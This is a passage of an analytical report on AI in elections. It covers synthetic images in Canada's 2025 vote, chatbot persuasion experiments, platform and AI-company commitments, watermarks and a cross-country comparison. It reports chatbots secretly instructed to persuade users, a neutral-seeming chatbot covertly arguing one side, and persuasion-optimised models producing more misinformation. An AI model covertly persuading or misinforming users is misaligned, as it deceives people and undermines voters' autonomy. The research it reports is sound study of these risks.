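Researchers measured AI's role more systematically in Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025 than in Brazil's elections. Prime Minister Mark Carney's Liberals beat Pierre Poilievre's Conservatives by about two and a half percentage points in the national vote. One research team measured what share of election images on three platforms was synthetic and how often people viewed them. Another tested whether a chatbot could change Canadians' preference between the two leaders. For India, there is a comparable sample of messages that went viral on WhatsApp, but no such experiment.

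### Collecting and checking the images

Livernoche and colleagues collected posts from 24 April, four days before the vote, to 29 April, the day after it. They searched X through a paid data feed, using keywords such as "carney", "poilievre" and "#cdnpoli", and ran similar searches on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, and on a set of Reddit forums. They kept only posts with an image, and on X they dropped reposts and posts from accounts with fewer than 100 followers to limit spam. This left 187,778 posts, nearly two-thirds of them from X.

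The sample has no audio and nothing from Facebook, TikTok or private chats. The follower threshold also excludes accounts like those Meta removed before Taiwan's 2026 elections, most of which had no followers, according to Meta.

Livernoche and colleagues trained their own detector on more than five million images, many of them political or news pictures. They tested it on 1,220 images from the same social media data, which they had labeled by hand as 1,057 real and 163 synthetic, using reverse image searches and file metadata. The detector correctly classified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the synthetic ones. They call every image it flagged a "deepfake", including jokes and decorative art, so their figures are for synthetic images in general.

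### Is 5.9% too low?

The detector flagged 5.9% of the posts, about 11,000. Livernoche and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because the detector rarely flags a genuine image but misses more than a fifth of the synthetic ones. Their error rates can be used to check this for each platform, with the usual correction for detector errors.

| Platform | Posts with images | Flagged | Share after correction | Flags likely to be wrong |
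|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 121,168 | 7.9% | 9.2% | About 1 in 11 |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 3.3% | 3.2% | About 1 in 4 |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 2.2% | 1.8% | More than 1 in 3 |
| All three | 187,778 | 5.9% | 6.6% | About 1 in 8 |

The estimate is conservative for X and for the total, but probably too high for Bluesky. With these error rates, missed fakes outnumber false alarms only when the detector flags more than about 3.5% of posts.

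The correction is uncertain because the 99.2% figure reflects only eight mistakes in 1,057 images. A sample of that size cannot rule out a true false-positive rate of 1.5% instead of 0.8%. At that rate, the corrected total would be 5.8%, almost the same as the reported figure. The images whose origin the team could establish may also have been easier to classify than the rest. A fair estimate of the total is roughly 5% to 8%.

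### Who posted them, and who saw them

The detector flagged synthetic images in 9.2% of posts from right-leaning accounts, compared with 3.9% for left-leaning accounts and 5.0% for accounts whose leaning was unclear. A language model inferred each account's leaning from five recent posts. The team checked 200 accounts by hand and found the labels accurate, but more than a third of all posts came from accounts the model could not classify.

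Much of the gap between left and right comes from where people posted. More than half of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where synthetic images were rare among all groups, while 94% of the right-leaning posts were on X. On X, 9.7% of right-leaning posts and 6.5% of left-leaning posts were flagged, and on Bluesky the left's share was slightly higher than the right's. If left-leaning accounts had divided their posts between platforms as right-leaning ones did, about 6.2% of their posts would have been flagged. That leaves a difference of about three points, though a few very active accounts could explain some of it.

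Another model sorted the flagged images by apparent purpose into seven types: defamatory, conspiratorial, propaganda, fabricated (imitating news or real events), hateful, benign and non-political. Benign and non-political images together made up 49.4%, although Livernoche and colleagues write that they were the majority. Many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits or overlays. Defamatory images were much more common on X than on Bluesky. The team gives no error rate for this sorting, which is harder than detection because the same picture can be used as a joke or a smear.

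Synthetic images appeared in 7.9% of the sampled posts on X, but those posts had only 0.5% of the views when views were counted six months later. The average post with a synthetic image therefore had about one-seventeenth as many views as the average post with a genuine one. Posts with politically harmful synthetic images had 0.1% of the views. X does not seem to have targeted synthetic images for removal, since 13.8% of the posts containing them had disappeared after six months, compared with 13.0% of the others.

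The images may have had low reach because of who posted them rather than because people scrolled past them. Most came from accounts with small followings, and accounts with many followers seldom posted any, so genuine photographs from the same accounts might have done just as badly. Researchers could test this by comparing the reach of synthetic and genuine images posted by the same account.

Livernoche and colleagues conclude that synthetic images were present but did not substantially shape what people paid attention to. They warn about the fabricated type, which was less common but drew more views than most other political types, and they see the main danger in a few believable forgeries rather than a large number of fakes. Their measurements support the point about views, but they did not ask viewers whether they believed the images. An average over thousands of posts is also weak evidence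 about a single forgery like the Slovak recording.

### Talking to a chatbot about Carney and Poilievre

In the other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) exposed participants to AI dialogues instead of measuring what content circulated. Their Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants, of whom 938 preferred Carney and 592 preferred Poilievre. The news agency AFP reported in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that participants in the project came from online platforms for paid tasks.

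Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Carney) to 100 (strongly for Poilievre) and chose the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 17. The team then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for Carney or one that argued for Poilievre. The team also instructed about half of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. After the conversation, participants placed themselves on the scale again. The experiment closely followed an American version, in which the conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

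The Canadian experiment had no control group, so its main result is the gap between people who talked to a chatbot supporting Carney and people who talked to one supporting Poilievre. When the chatbots could use facts, that gap was 10 points on the 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 to 12.6. Compared with their own starting points, people moved on average 4.6 points towards Carney or 5.2 towards Poilievre. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a repost of a Cornell University press release, reports that voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. These results can both be true because the averages include people who already strongly favoured the candidate and had little room to move further.

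Besides measuring preferences on a scale, Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Among those who talked to the Carney chatbot, the share choosing his party rose by 5 percentage points. The Poilievre chatbot raised his party's share by 7 points when it used facts and by 2.5 when it did not. Neither chatbot significantly increased how likely its candidate's supporters said they were to vote, and most participants had already said they were certain or nearly certain to vote.

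The GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models used in the experiment did not clearly differ in how persuasive they were. Anyone can download DeepSeek and Llama models, so account bans like OpenAI's would not stop a campaign from using them.

It is less clear whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they did. But Lin and colleagues write in the study's supplement that they told the American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral, and explained only afterwards that it had been instructed to persuade them. This matters because DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased. A chatbot with a party's logo on it might be less persuasive than the ones in the experiment.

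### Accuracy and persistence

Lin and colleagues had another AI model score the chatbots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. On a test set of 207 news articles, that model agreed with three professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The Canadian chatbots averaged about 78, but this average does not show how many statements were false.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, states that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate across countries. That describes the United States better than Canada. Donald Trump's chatbot scored about 22 points below Kamala Harris's for accuracy, while Poilievre's scored only about 2 points below Carney's when both could use facts and 7 points below when they could not.

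Removing facts cut the 10-point Canadian gap to about 4 points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a much larger experiment, in which 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive set-up moved opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed. The most persuasive models gave the most information and also made the most errors. A campaign that optimised a chatbot only for persuasion would probably get one that misinformed people more, even if nobody told it to lie.

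Nobody measured how long the Canadian shift lasted. In the United States, the team contacted participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the immediate change in candidate preference remained, or about a quarter if everyone who didn't respond had returned to their original view. Both estimates compare each person's early and late changes. A direct comparison of the two groups at follow-up also found about a quarter of the original gap, but too few people took part in the follow-up to distinguish that from zero.

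Even so, the chatbots' immediate effects were large by the standards of campaigns. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. The often repeated finding that chatbots were about four times as persuasive as advertisements comes from the American experiment, where the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points. The Canadian shifts were larger. But an advertisement takes about 30 seconds and reaches people who did not ask for it, while the participants in these experiments agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics.

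### An effect per conversation and the number of conversations

The effect of any kind of persuasion on an electorate depends on how much it changes the average person it reaches and on how many people it reaches:

average shift across all voters = share of voters reached × average shift among those reached

Nearly 20 million Canadians voted. If each conversation raised Carney's vote by 5 points, as in the experiment, his party would have needed about 4 million voters to have one to gain one percentage point nationally. This assumes that the effect lasts until polling day and that the other side has no chatbot. If 1% of voters had such a conversation, the gain would be 0.05 points.

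*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on this distinction, argues that research has concentrated too much on the effect per person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that frontier AI was more persuasive in written conversation than the human experts it faced, but it too argues that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than its power to persuade each of them.

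Campaigns can also use AI to write messages for voters to read, rather than to converse with them. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that reading an AI-written message shifted people's views on policies such as a carbon tax. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If these results hold in elections, a party could get some of the effect of a conversation from ordinary text, which is easier to distribute. However, participants in these experiments had a reason to read to the end, unlike someone scrolling past a ten-word comment in Ghana or the Philippines.

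The closest test of ordinary chatbot use comes from the United States. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject. A third group used only the ordinary chatbot.

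The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal for a monthly payment of $1,500, this corresponds to a shift in votes of about 1 percentage point for the secret persuasion, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and about 21 points for the open conversation.

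The gap had two causes. First, the chatbot found an opening in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Second, even among people who saw the subject mentioned, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People in the secret group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

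This experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly swing an election by slightly changing its chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about parties, because they can argue openly and choose whom to contact. Suppliers in India were already selling phone calls in which a politician's cloned voice answers voters. These calls reach people who did not seek out a chatbot, but those people are not paid to stay on the line. The American study also concerned a policy rather than a candidate, although Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a high-profile election.

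### How often voters ask

Estimates of how many voters consult chatbots seem to conflict. Surveys cited in Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* found that 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that, before the local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of British voters had used one to help decide how to vote. But according to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

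The surveys count people, whereas Anthropic counted conversations. If someone has 200 conversations in the months before an election and asks about the candidates in one of them, a survey counts that person in full, but only 0.5% of their conversations are about the candidates. That one conversation may still influence their vote, since a single conversation was enough to have an effect in the Canadian experiment. But the chatbots in that experiment were instructed to win people over to a candidate, and the ones people consult on their own normally are not, so the Canadian result does not show what happens when a voter asks a chatbot for advice.

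### Trials in Benin and Brazil

Two field experiments outside the United States and Europe could help fill the gap, though neither appears to have published results. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (2026), the registration of a trial led by Eke and colleagues, describes an experiment around Benin's presidential election of 12 April 2026. The team planned to recruit about 3,000 university students and randomly divide them into three equal groups. One group would get nothing, one would get a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and one would get both that chatbot and a fact-checking one.

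The students could use the chatbots as much as they liked, and the researchers planned to record how often they did, what they asked about, whether they voted and for whom. The trial can therefore measure both exposure and its effect, which the Canadian experiment could not. However, its chatbot was not instructed to favour a candidate, and the team encouraged use by paying for the data and offering quiz rewards. Only 32% of people in Benin have internet access, so students with free access to a chatbot do not represent the electorate well. The trial runs until June 2027.

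The Brazilian experiment took place on WhatsApp around the October 2026 elections. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes short conversations between an AI system and people who distrust Brazil's electoral institutions. The researchers wanted to see whether the conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories and strengthen trust in the vote. They did not set out to measure support for any candidate. If the conversations work, the result would be relevant to Brazil's dispute over false claims about voting machines.

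## What platforms and AI companies did

A few companies own the platforms where most of this synthetic content spread, and some of them also make the tools that produce it. They can remove a post or close an account without waiting for a court. On 16 February 2024, after Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia had already voted, technology companies at a security conference in Munich jointly promised to act against deceptive AI in that year's elections. Twenty-seven companies signed the agreement, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

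### The Munich accord

AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that do one of two things. They fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or they give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The companies made eight commitments "through 2024":

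1. Develop technology, such as watermarks, that helps to identify AI-generated content.
2. Assess their AI models for the risk of misuse.
3. Seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms.
4. Seek to deal with it appropriately, while protecting satire and political expression.
5. Share tools and information with one another.
6. Tell the public about their policies.
7. Consult civil society groups and academics.
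8. Support public education.

Most of the accord's commitments are promises to try. The accord is voluntary and sets no targets, deadlines or penalties, and the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, called its promises "entirely unenforceable". Its definition of deceptive content excludes written text, such as the ChatGPT comments in Ghana. It also excludes most of Bangladesh's invented voters, because they impersonated nobody. AI models sold mainly to businesses are exempt too.

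A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the companies' reports with their promises. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from US senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two. Across all three, their reports addressed an average of 66% of the commitments. The reviewers accepted each company's account without checking it, because the accord gave outsiders no right to audit and set no common measures.

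The review does not separate results by country, and no published assessment appears to cover the signatories' work in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The individual cases provide only partial evidence. ElevenLabs, which answered all three requests, banned several users after reports from Indian fact-checkers. X gave Warner little detail on how it detected AI content. It could argue that the accord did not cover the fake accounts it had left up in Ghana, because they posted text.

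### Promises made in 2026

The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024, and the companies do not appear to have jointly renewed them. In March 2026, Warner (2026) wrote to companies including Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky and Canva, asking for new public commitments before the US midterm elections. Warner wanted AI companies to share their detection tools with platforms and news organisations, and to require firms that resell their products to keep the provenance marks. Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), an open letter published in June by two dozen American civil society groups, asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord.

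Some companies made their own promises, mostly about the United States. According to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026), OpenAI prohibited mass-produced campaign messages for or against a candidate. This rule would cover much of what the Ghanaian and Philippine operators asked ChatGPT to write. OpenAI also arranged for the Associated Press to supply election results for the United States and Brazil. By June, Microsoft had not updated its 2024 plans, and Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy.

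The most formal commitments outside the United States came in Brazil. On 16 July 2026, Google, Kwai, LinkedIn, Meta, Telegram, TikTok and X signed memoranda with the electoral court (TSE). Kaucz (2026) reported in *TSE firma cooperação com big techs e empresas de IA* that ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the court's permanent programme against disinformation. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, and only the court's president spoke.

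A week later, the TSE (2026) signed a memorandum with Google that obliges the company to receive reports of specific posts from the court's disinformation alert system. Google then assesses each post under its own policies, with no deadline for replying. Either side can withdraw at any time by written notice, and the agreement ends on 31 December 2026. The agreement is therefore much weaker than a court order, which Google must obey and which the memorandum treats separately.

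The court's binding rules went further, requiring platforms with over 5 million users in Brazil to explain how they would limit risks to the election, according to Sacchitiello (2026), in *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições*. Google's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) relies heavily on rules that YouTube applies worldwide. One bans using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness to make a channel appear to have that person's approval. The plan's table of banned election claims gives examples such as false reports that a candidate has died or is too young to stand. It doesn't mention false reports that a candidate has withdrawn, the trick used in Buenos Aires and Bangladesh, although YouTube's rules on manipulated content might cover them.

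### Meta's one per cent

In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the AI deception people had feared had not appeared on a large scale. Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation rated by fact-checkers during election periods in 11 places, including Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Pakistan.

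Clegg's figure was a share of all fact-checked misinformation, which presumably included health rumours and celebrity hoaxes. News reports often repeated it as a share of *election* misinformation, as in PetaPixel's headline *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024). The AI share of election misinformation would be higher if many of the fact-checked items had nothing to do with politics.

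The figure also leaves out everything that fact-checkers didn't rate, including posts they never saw, private WhatsApp messages, and synthetic content that wasn't false, such as a labelled cartoon. Meta generally exempted politicians' own posts from fact-checking, which would exclude much of what parties published openly. The figure counts ratings rather than views, so a widely watched forgery could count the same as one that few people saw. PetaPixel noted that Clegg did not discuss impressions.

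Combining 11 elections can also hide a problem in a small country. Suppose that fact-checkers rated 10,000 items, 200 of them from one small country, and that 12% of those 200 were AI-made. If 0.5% of the rest were AI-made, the total would be 73 AI-made items, or 0.7%. Meta did not publish the figures by country.

Other fact-checking counts for 2024 were higher, including Project Shakti's 2% and BOOM's 8.35% in India, though BOOM's total includes AI items unrelated to politics. Clegg's claim that AI was a small part of the falsehoods fact-checkers handled is credible, but his figure does not support his conclusion that its impact was "modest and limited in scope", because it does not measure how many people saw the AI content or believed it.

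Clegg also reported that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of five American politicians in the month before the US vote. There was no equivalent figure for candidates in India, Indonesia or Brazil.

### Fact-checking since 2024

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking on its platforms in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It did not end its partnerships with fact-checkers in other countries, but there appears to be no public record of which ones it has since kept, cut or expanded in the countries covered here. Fact-checkers in Bangladesh, Brazil, India and Taiwan were still publishing in 2025 and 2026, but they could have done so without Meta paying them or attaching their findings to posts.

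Cuts could do more damage where fact-checkers depend on Meta's money. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, for example, began with a grant from the company. According to the June 2026 open letter, whose complaint concerned the United States, several platforms had reduced their election programmes over the previous year and a half, and professional fact-checking has been more effective in studies than user notes alone. User notes could be less effective in countries with fewer contributors, but no published study has tested this in the elections described here.

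### Labels, metadata and watermarks

A platform can learn that a file is AI-generated from the uploader, from a mark that the AI tool added, or from detection software. Each method can fail before the file reaches a voter.

| Method | How it works | What happens when somebody copies or forwards the file |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader's declaration | The person posting ticks a box and the platform shows a label | The label stays on the original post, so a downloaded copy loses it |
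| Signed metadata | The AI tool attaches a record of how it made or edited the file, with a digital signature | A screenshot omits the record, and many apps delete it when they compress the file |
| Invisible watermark | The AI tool makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound that matching software can recognise | It often survives compression, but heavy editing can weaken or remove it |
| Visible watermark | The tool or creator prints a logo or notice on the picture | It survives forwarding, but anyone can crop or cover it |
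| Detection software | A program looks for statistical traces of AI | Compression and cropping can erase the traces |

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The signature shows whether anyone has changed the metadata, but it cannot stop someone from deleting it. Google's SynthID is the best-known invisible watermark. Bernard reports that OpenAI puts both kinds of mark on its media and offers a tool for checking images, but warns that a determined person can strip the marks. CyberScoop quoted a similar warning from experts in 2024, and Rappler reported Clegg saying that people could tamper with watermarks. The Munich accord says that no combination of these techniques can remove the risk.

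A mark is strong evidence that AI made a file, but the absence of one shows very little, because the maker may have removed it or used a downloadable model that never added one. This limits how much marks can help someone falsely accused, since a genuine recording of a bribe and a forgery with its mark removed would both be unmarked. Cameras and phones that sign genuine recordings could help in such disputes, but recordings from older phones would still be open to challenge.

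In Bangladesh, Jamaat supporters used Veo 3 to make street interviews in June 2025. The videos probably carried SynthID, the watermark Google applies to everything its AI products generate, but none of the clips that Toma found on Facebook had an AI label. Meta says it relies on C2PA metadata to recognise AI-made posts, and that metadata could easily have been lost before upload. A fact-checker later used SynthID to expose a fake picture of a student leader and a murder suspect, so the watermark can survive online sharing. Platforms could check for it automatically at upload if companies gave one another access to their detectors, as Warner asked.

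Requiring uploaders to declare AI content depends on their honesty and on the platform's willingness to punish those who don't declare. Someone forging a candidate's confession has good reason not to declare it. Even the pages that openly specialised in AI videos before Bangladesh's 2026 election left most of their uploads unlabelled, and most of the AI items that Lupa counted in Brazil had no label.

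### Private messages

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Meta therefore cannot check a video before one family group forwards it to another, and can usually see it only if a recipient reports it. Even a perfect system for labelling public posts would not cover a forgery sent directly as a file.

The Munich accord does not fill this gap, because its commitments on detection and response cover only content "intended for public distribution". The tools available to WhatsApp slow the spread of messages or give readers information about them, but do not assess the content. The app tags messages as "forwarded many times" and limits how many chats can receive them at once. Users can also send suspicious clips to a fact-checking tipline, as in India, but a tipline receives only clips that somebody already doubts.

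Officials can also use WhatsApp to reach voters. Clegg reports that India's Election Commission sent voting reminders to around 400 million WhatsApp users in 2024. An electoral authority could use such a list to deny a false report that a candidate had withdrawn. The authority would need rules to stop officials from using the list against opponents, and voters would have to trust the sender.

These systems don't cover voice-cloned phone calls. The listener has no post to report and usually no file to check, and the poor sound quality of a phone line hides some of the flaws that might reveal a clone. The best opportunity to intervene is before the call, when a cloning company can ask for proof of consent or a phone company can look for mass dialling.

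### YouTube's search for candidates' faces

On 26 August 2026, ten days into Brazil's official campaign and 39 days before the first round of voting, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) and Google began encouraging candidates to use a YouTube tool called Likeness ID. Diário da Região's *TSE e Google lançam ferramenta para proteger candidatos de deepfakes* (2026) reports that the tool was open to any user over 18 and looked for synthetic content depicting people who had registered.

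Candidates register for the tool with an official document and a selfie, according to ThreatCluster's *TSE and Google Launch Tool to Combat Deepfakes in Elections* (2026). YouTube then scans videos for the candidate's face and notifies the candidate of possible matches. The candidate can ask YouTube to remove a video, and YouTube decides whether it breaks the rules. Candidates don't have to search for forgeries themselves, which should matter most to those in smaller races who cannot pay a monitoring team.

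YouTube's tool looks for faces, so it would be of little use against a recording like the Slovak one, which played cloned voices over still photographs. It also doesn't cover invented voters, dead leaders or candidates who don't register, and it doesn't search WhatsApp or other platforms. A candidate could use it to find embarrassing genuine footage and claim that AI made it, so YouTube's reviewers have to distinguish real footage from fake.

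Neither Google nor the court appears to have published how many candidates registered, how many matches the tool found or how many videos YouTube removed. Those numbers would show whether people used the tool. Researchers could test whether it worked by checking how many of the deepfakes that Lupa found on YouTube it missed.

### How fast platforms answered authorities

| Case | What the authority asked for | Known response |
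|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, September 2023 | Block or label one recording | TikTok acted first and Meta began blocking it late the same evening, but it stayed on Telegram |
| South Korea, elections from 2022 to 2025 | Delete illegal election posts of every kind | Average of 3.5 days on Korean platforms and 13.6 days on foreign ones |
| Bangladesh, January 2026 | Remove rumours and harmful posts | Platforms promptly removed 29%, according to the government |
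| Brazil, August 2026 | Remove one football video | The court gave Instagram 24 hours |
| Taiwan, November 2026 | Act on nearly 2,700 Threads accounts | Meta removed them and said it had already disabled many |

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the platforms. They suggest, however, that companies act fastest when dealing with a single identified file. In Slovakia, fact-checkers had analysed the recording and platforms could search for copies of it. The Korean and Bangladeshi authorities sent platforms thousands of separate posts, and somebody had to assess each one. India has the strictest deadline, three hours, but there appear to be no published figures on how often platforms meet it.

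Companies have a reason to refuse some requests. Clegg wrote that Meta's error rates were too high and that it removed too much harmless content. Rappler reported that Meta also argues its systems judge whether a post is false, regardless of who or what made it. Both arguments are reasonable but would be more convincing if the companies published how many requests they received from each country, how many they refused and why.

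### Unequal attention to languages

Speed also depends on whether anyone at the company understands the post. Meta's *Our approach to elections* (2023) says that around 40,000 people worked on safety and security, and that the company had nearly 100 partners working on misinformation. Those are worldwide totals, which do not show how many people could review a post in Bangla, Tamil or Taglish. European Union law requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Outsiders can therefore look up the figure for Slovak, which about five million people speak, but not for Bangla, which has more than 200 million speakers.

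The Oversight Board (2024), which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, warned companies not to neglect elections in less profitable markets, where failures can harm human rights the most. CIVICUS lists unequal moderation across languages among the weaknesses that disinformation exploits in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

The Munich accord says that AI can help moderators work consistently across many languages, and Google's plan for Brazil says that YouTube enforces its rules in several languages. Researchers could test these claims by taking posts in several languages that fact-checkers had found false and comparing how many the platform had labelled in each language and how quickly.

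A shortage of Bangla speakers cannot explain why Facebook left the Veo clips unlabelled, because software can read a watermark without understanding the video's language. Labels were also missing from English posts by the US candidates that a detector had flagged as AI-made.

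## What the cases share, and how global risk assessments have read them

Most platform and AI company reports cover 2024, and most international assessments of AI in elections rely on evidence from that year. Later elections have added cases, some with far more video. The table lists the cases by date, and its column on votes includes any comparison that could show that synthetic content changed how people voted.

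| Country and year | Main use | Maker | Disclosed? | Best evidence of reach | Evidence of effect on votes | Authority's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2023 | Forged audio of a candidate | Unknown | No | Over 130,000 views | None; his party finished close to its last polls | Police warning; regulator asked platforms to block or label it |
| Bangladesh, January 2024 | Videos of candidates falsely withdrawing | Unknown | No | None | None | Commission asked Meta to remove disinformation |
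| Taiwan, January 2024 | Forged endorsement, AI presenters | Network linked to the Chinese state | No | Few users heard the endorsement, according to Microsoft | Expert opinion only | Removal law that no candidate used |
| Pakistan, 2024 | Jailed leader's cloned voice | His party | Yes | 4.5 million for a five-hour rally | None | No known AI rule; internet disruption during the rally |
| Indonesia, 2024 | Cartoon candidate, revived dead president | Parties | Mostly obvious | 4.7 million views of the Suharto video | None | Court restricted altered candidate pictures in 2025 |
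| India, 2024 | Calls in cloned voices, dubbed speeches | Parties and their suppliers | Varied | About 1% of viral WhatsApp pictures and videos | None | Three-hour removal rule; labels from 2025 |
| South Korea, 2024 to 2026 | Realistic fakes of candidates | Mostly individuals and unknown makers | Varied | No national figure | None | 90-day ban; over 21,000 deletion requests |
| Ghana, 2024 | Posts and comments written by a chatbot | A company with an unknown client; others unknown | No | Few reactions per post | None | None known; OpenAI banned accounts |
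| Canada, 2025 | Images on social media | Mostly small accounts | Not measured | 0.5% of views of sampled posts on X | None for images; a chatbot experiment moved preferences | None known |
| Philippines, 2025 | Comments written by a chatbot | Marketing company, unknown client | No | Most comments had no reactions | None | Disclosure rules; OpenAI's findings came after the vote |
| Buenos Aires, 2025 | Video falsely announcing a withdrawal | Unknown | No | No published count | None | Tribunal ordered removal |
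| Bangladesh, 2026 | Invented voters, forged scenes | Party supporters, page owners, unknown makers | Mostly not | 23 million views of 70 clips in June 2025 | None | Ban on "dishonest intent"; no known penalty |
| Brazil, 2026 | Avatar, satire, false endorsements | Parties, supporters, unknown makers | About 40% labelled | Millions of views for some false endorsements | None | Labels, deepfake ban, 72-hour rule |
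| Taiwan, November 2026 | Face swaps, mocking videos, fake personas | Accounts linked to a Chinese company | No | Tens of millions of views | None | Officials reported accounts to Meta; prosecutors pursued local sharers |

### Open use, small shares and no established effect

In Pakistan, Indonesia, India and Brazil, parties released synthetic content under their own names. Nobody has identified who made the forgeries in Slovakia, Buenos Aires and Bangladesh, or the boycott audio in Pakistan. Researchers, companies or officials have traced covert accounts mainly in Taiwan, Ghana and the Philippines. A list of known makers will therefore include many campaigns that used AI openly, and it is a poor guide to who forges recordings.

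Commercial suppliers appear in several of these countries, including Indian voice-cloning studios and the marketing company behind the Philippine comments. Ghnaim (2026), in *How AI is used to influence global elections*, reports more than 500 documented companies in technology-driven political persuasion. Not all of them use generative AI.

Wherever researchers measured synthetic content as a share of a sample, as they did with WhatsApp forwards in India and image posts in Canada, the share was small. The largest figures, from Bangladesh and Taiwan, are total views, with no figures for other content to compare them to. Thirty million views over a year and a half would average about 1.3 per resident of Taiwan, though some people probably watched dozens of the videos and many watched none.

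No published study of these elections has shown that synthetic content changed votes. Researchers measured what circulated in India and Canada, and tested persuasion in Canada with chatbots that no party had deployed. No published study has followed the same voters from seeing the content to believing it to voting. Popular accounts often skip these steps. Ghnaim writes that Prabowo Subianto used his avatar to rebrand himself completely "and win the presidency", which readers could easily take to mean that the avatar won it for him.

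### Where the cases differ

Taiwan is the only place in the table where investigators have attributed much of the content to a foreign state. In Slovakia, an official suspected Russia but could not prove it. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) attributed one in five incidents worldwide to foreign actors in 2024, but an average like this describes neither Taiwan, where the share was high, nor Indonesia, where parties made the best-known items.

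The view counts in the reach column come from public platforms, so they undercount reach more in countries where people share political clips privately on WhatsApp or KakaoTalk. For India, a sample of donated WhatsApp messages partly fills the gap. There is no comparable sample from the 2026 campaigns in Brazil or Bangladesh.

Legal powers range from a vague ban in Bangladesh to a court in Brazil that writes rules and can remove candidates. Strong powers do not guarantee results. Abbas and colleagues counted 282 measures on false or harmful online information in force at the end of 2025, and found that what authorities achieve can differ substantially from what a law provides. Taiwan, for example, has not used its removal law.

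The amount of AI-generated content also depends heavily on the year of the election. Bangladesh and Taiwan each voted once before realistic video with speech became easy to generate and once afterwards, and investigators found far more synthetic video the second time. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an estimate that deepfakes made up 1.9% of the content fact-checkers reviewed around Bangladesh's 2024 vote. In 2026, AI-made items were about 12% of the election falsehoods in the combined records of nine fact-checking organisations. Better tools explain only part of this difference, because the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing and the opposition's boycott in 2024 left forgers little to gain.

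### Sexual deepfakes and the candidates who leave

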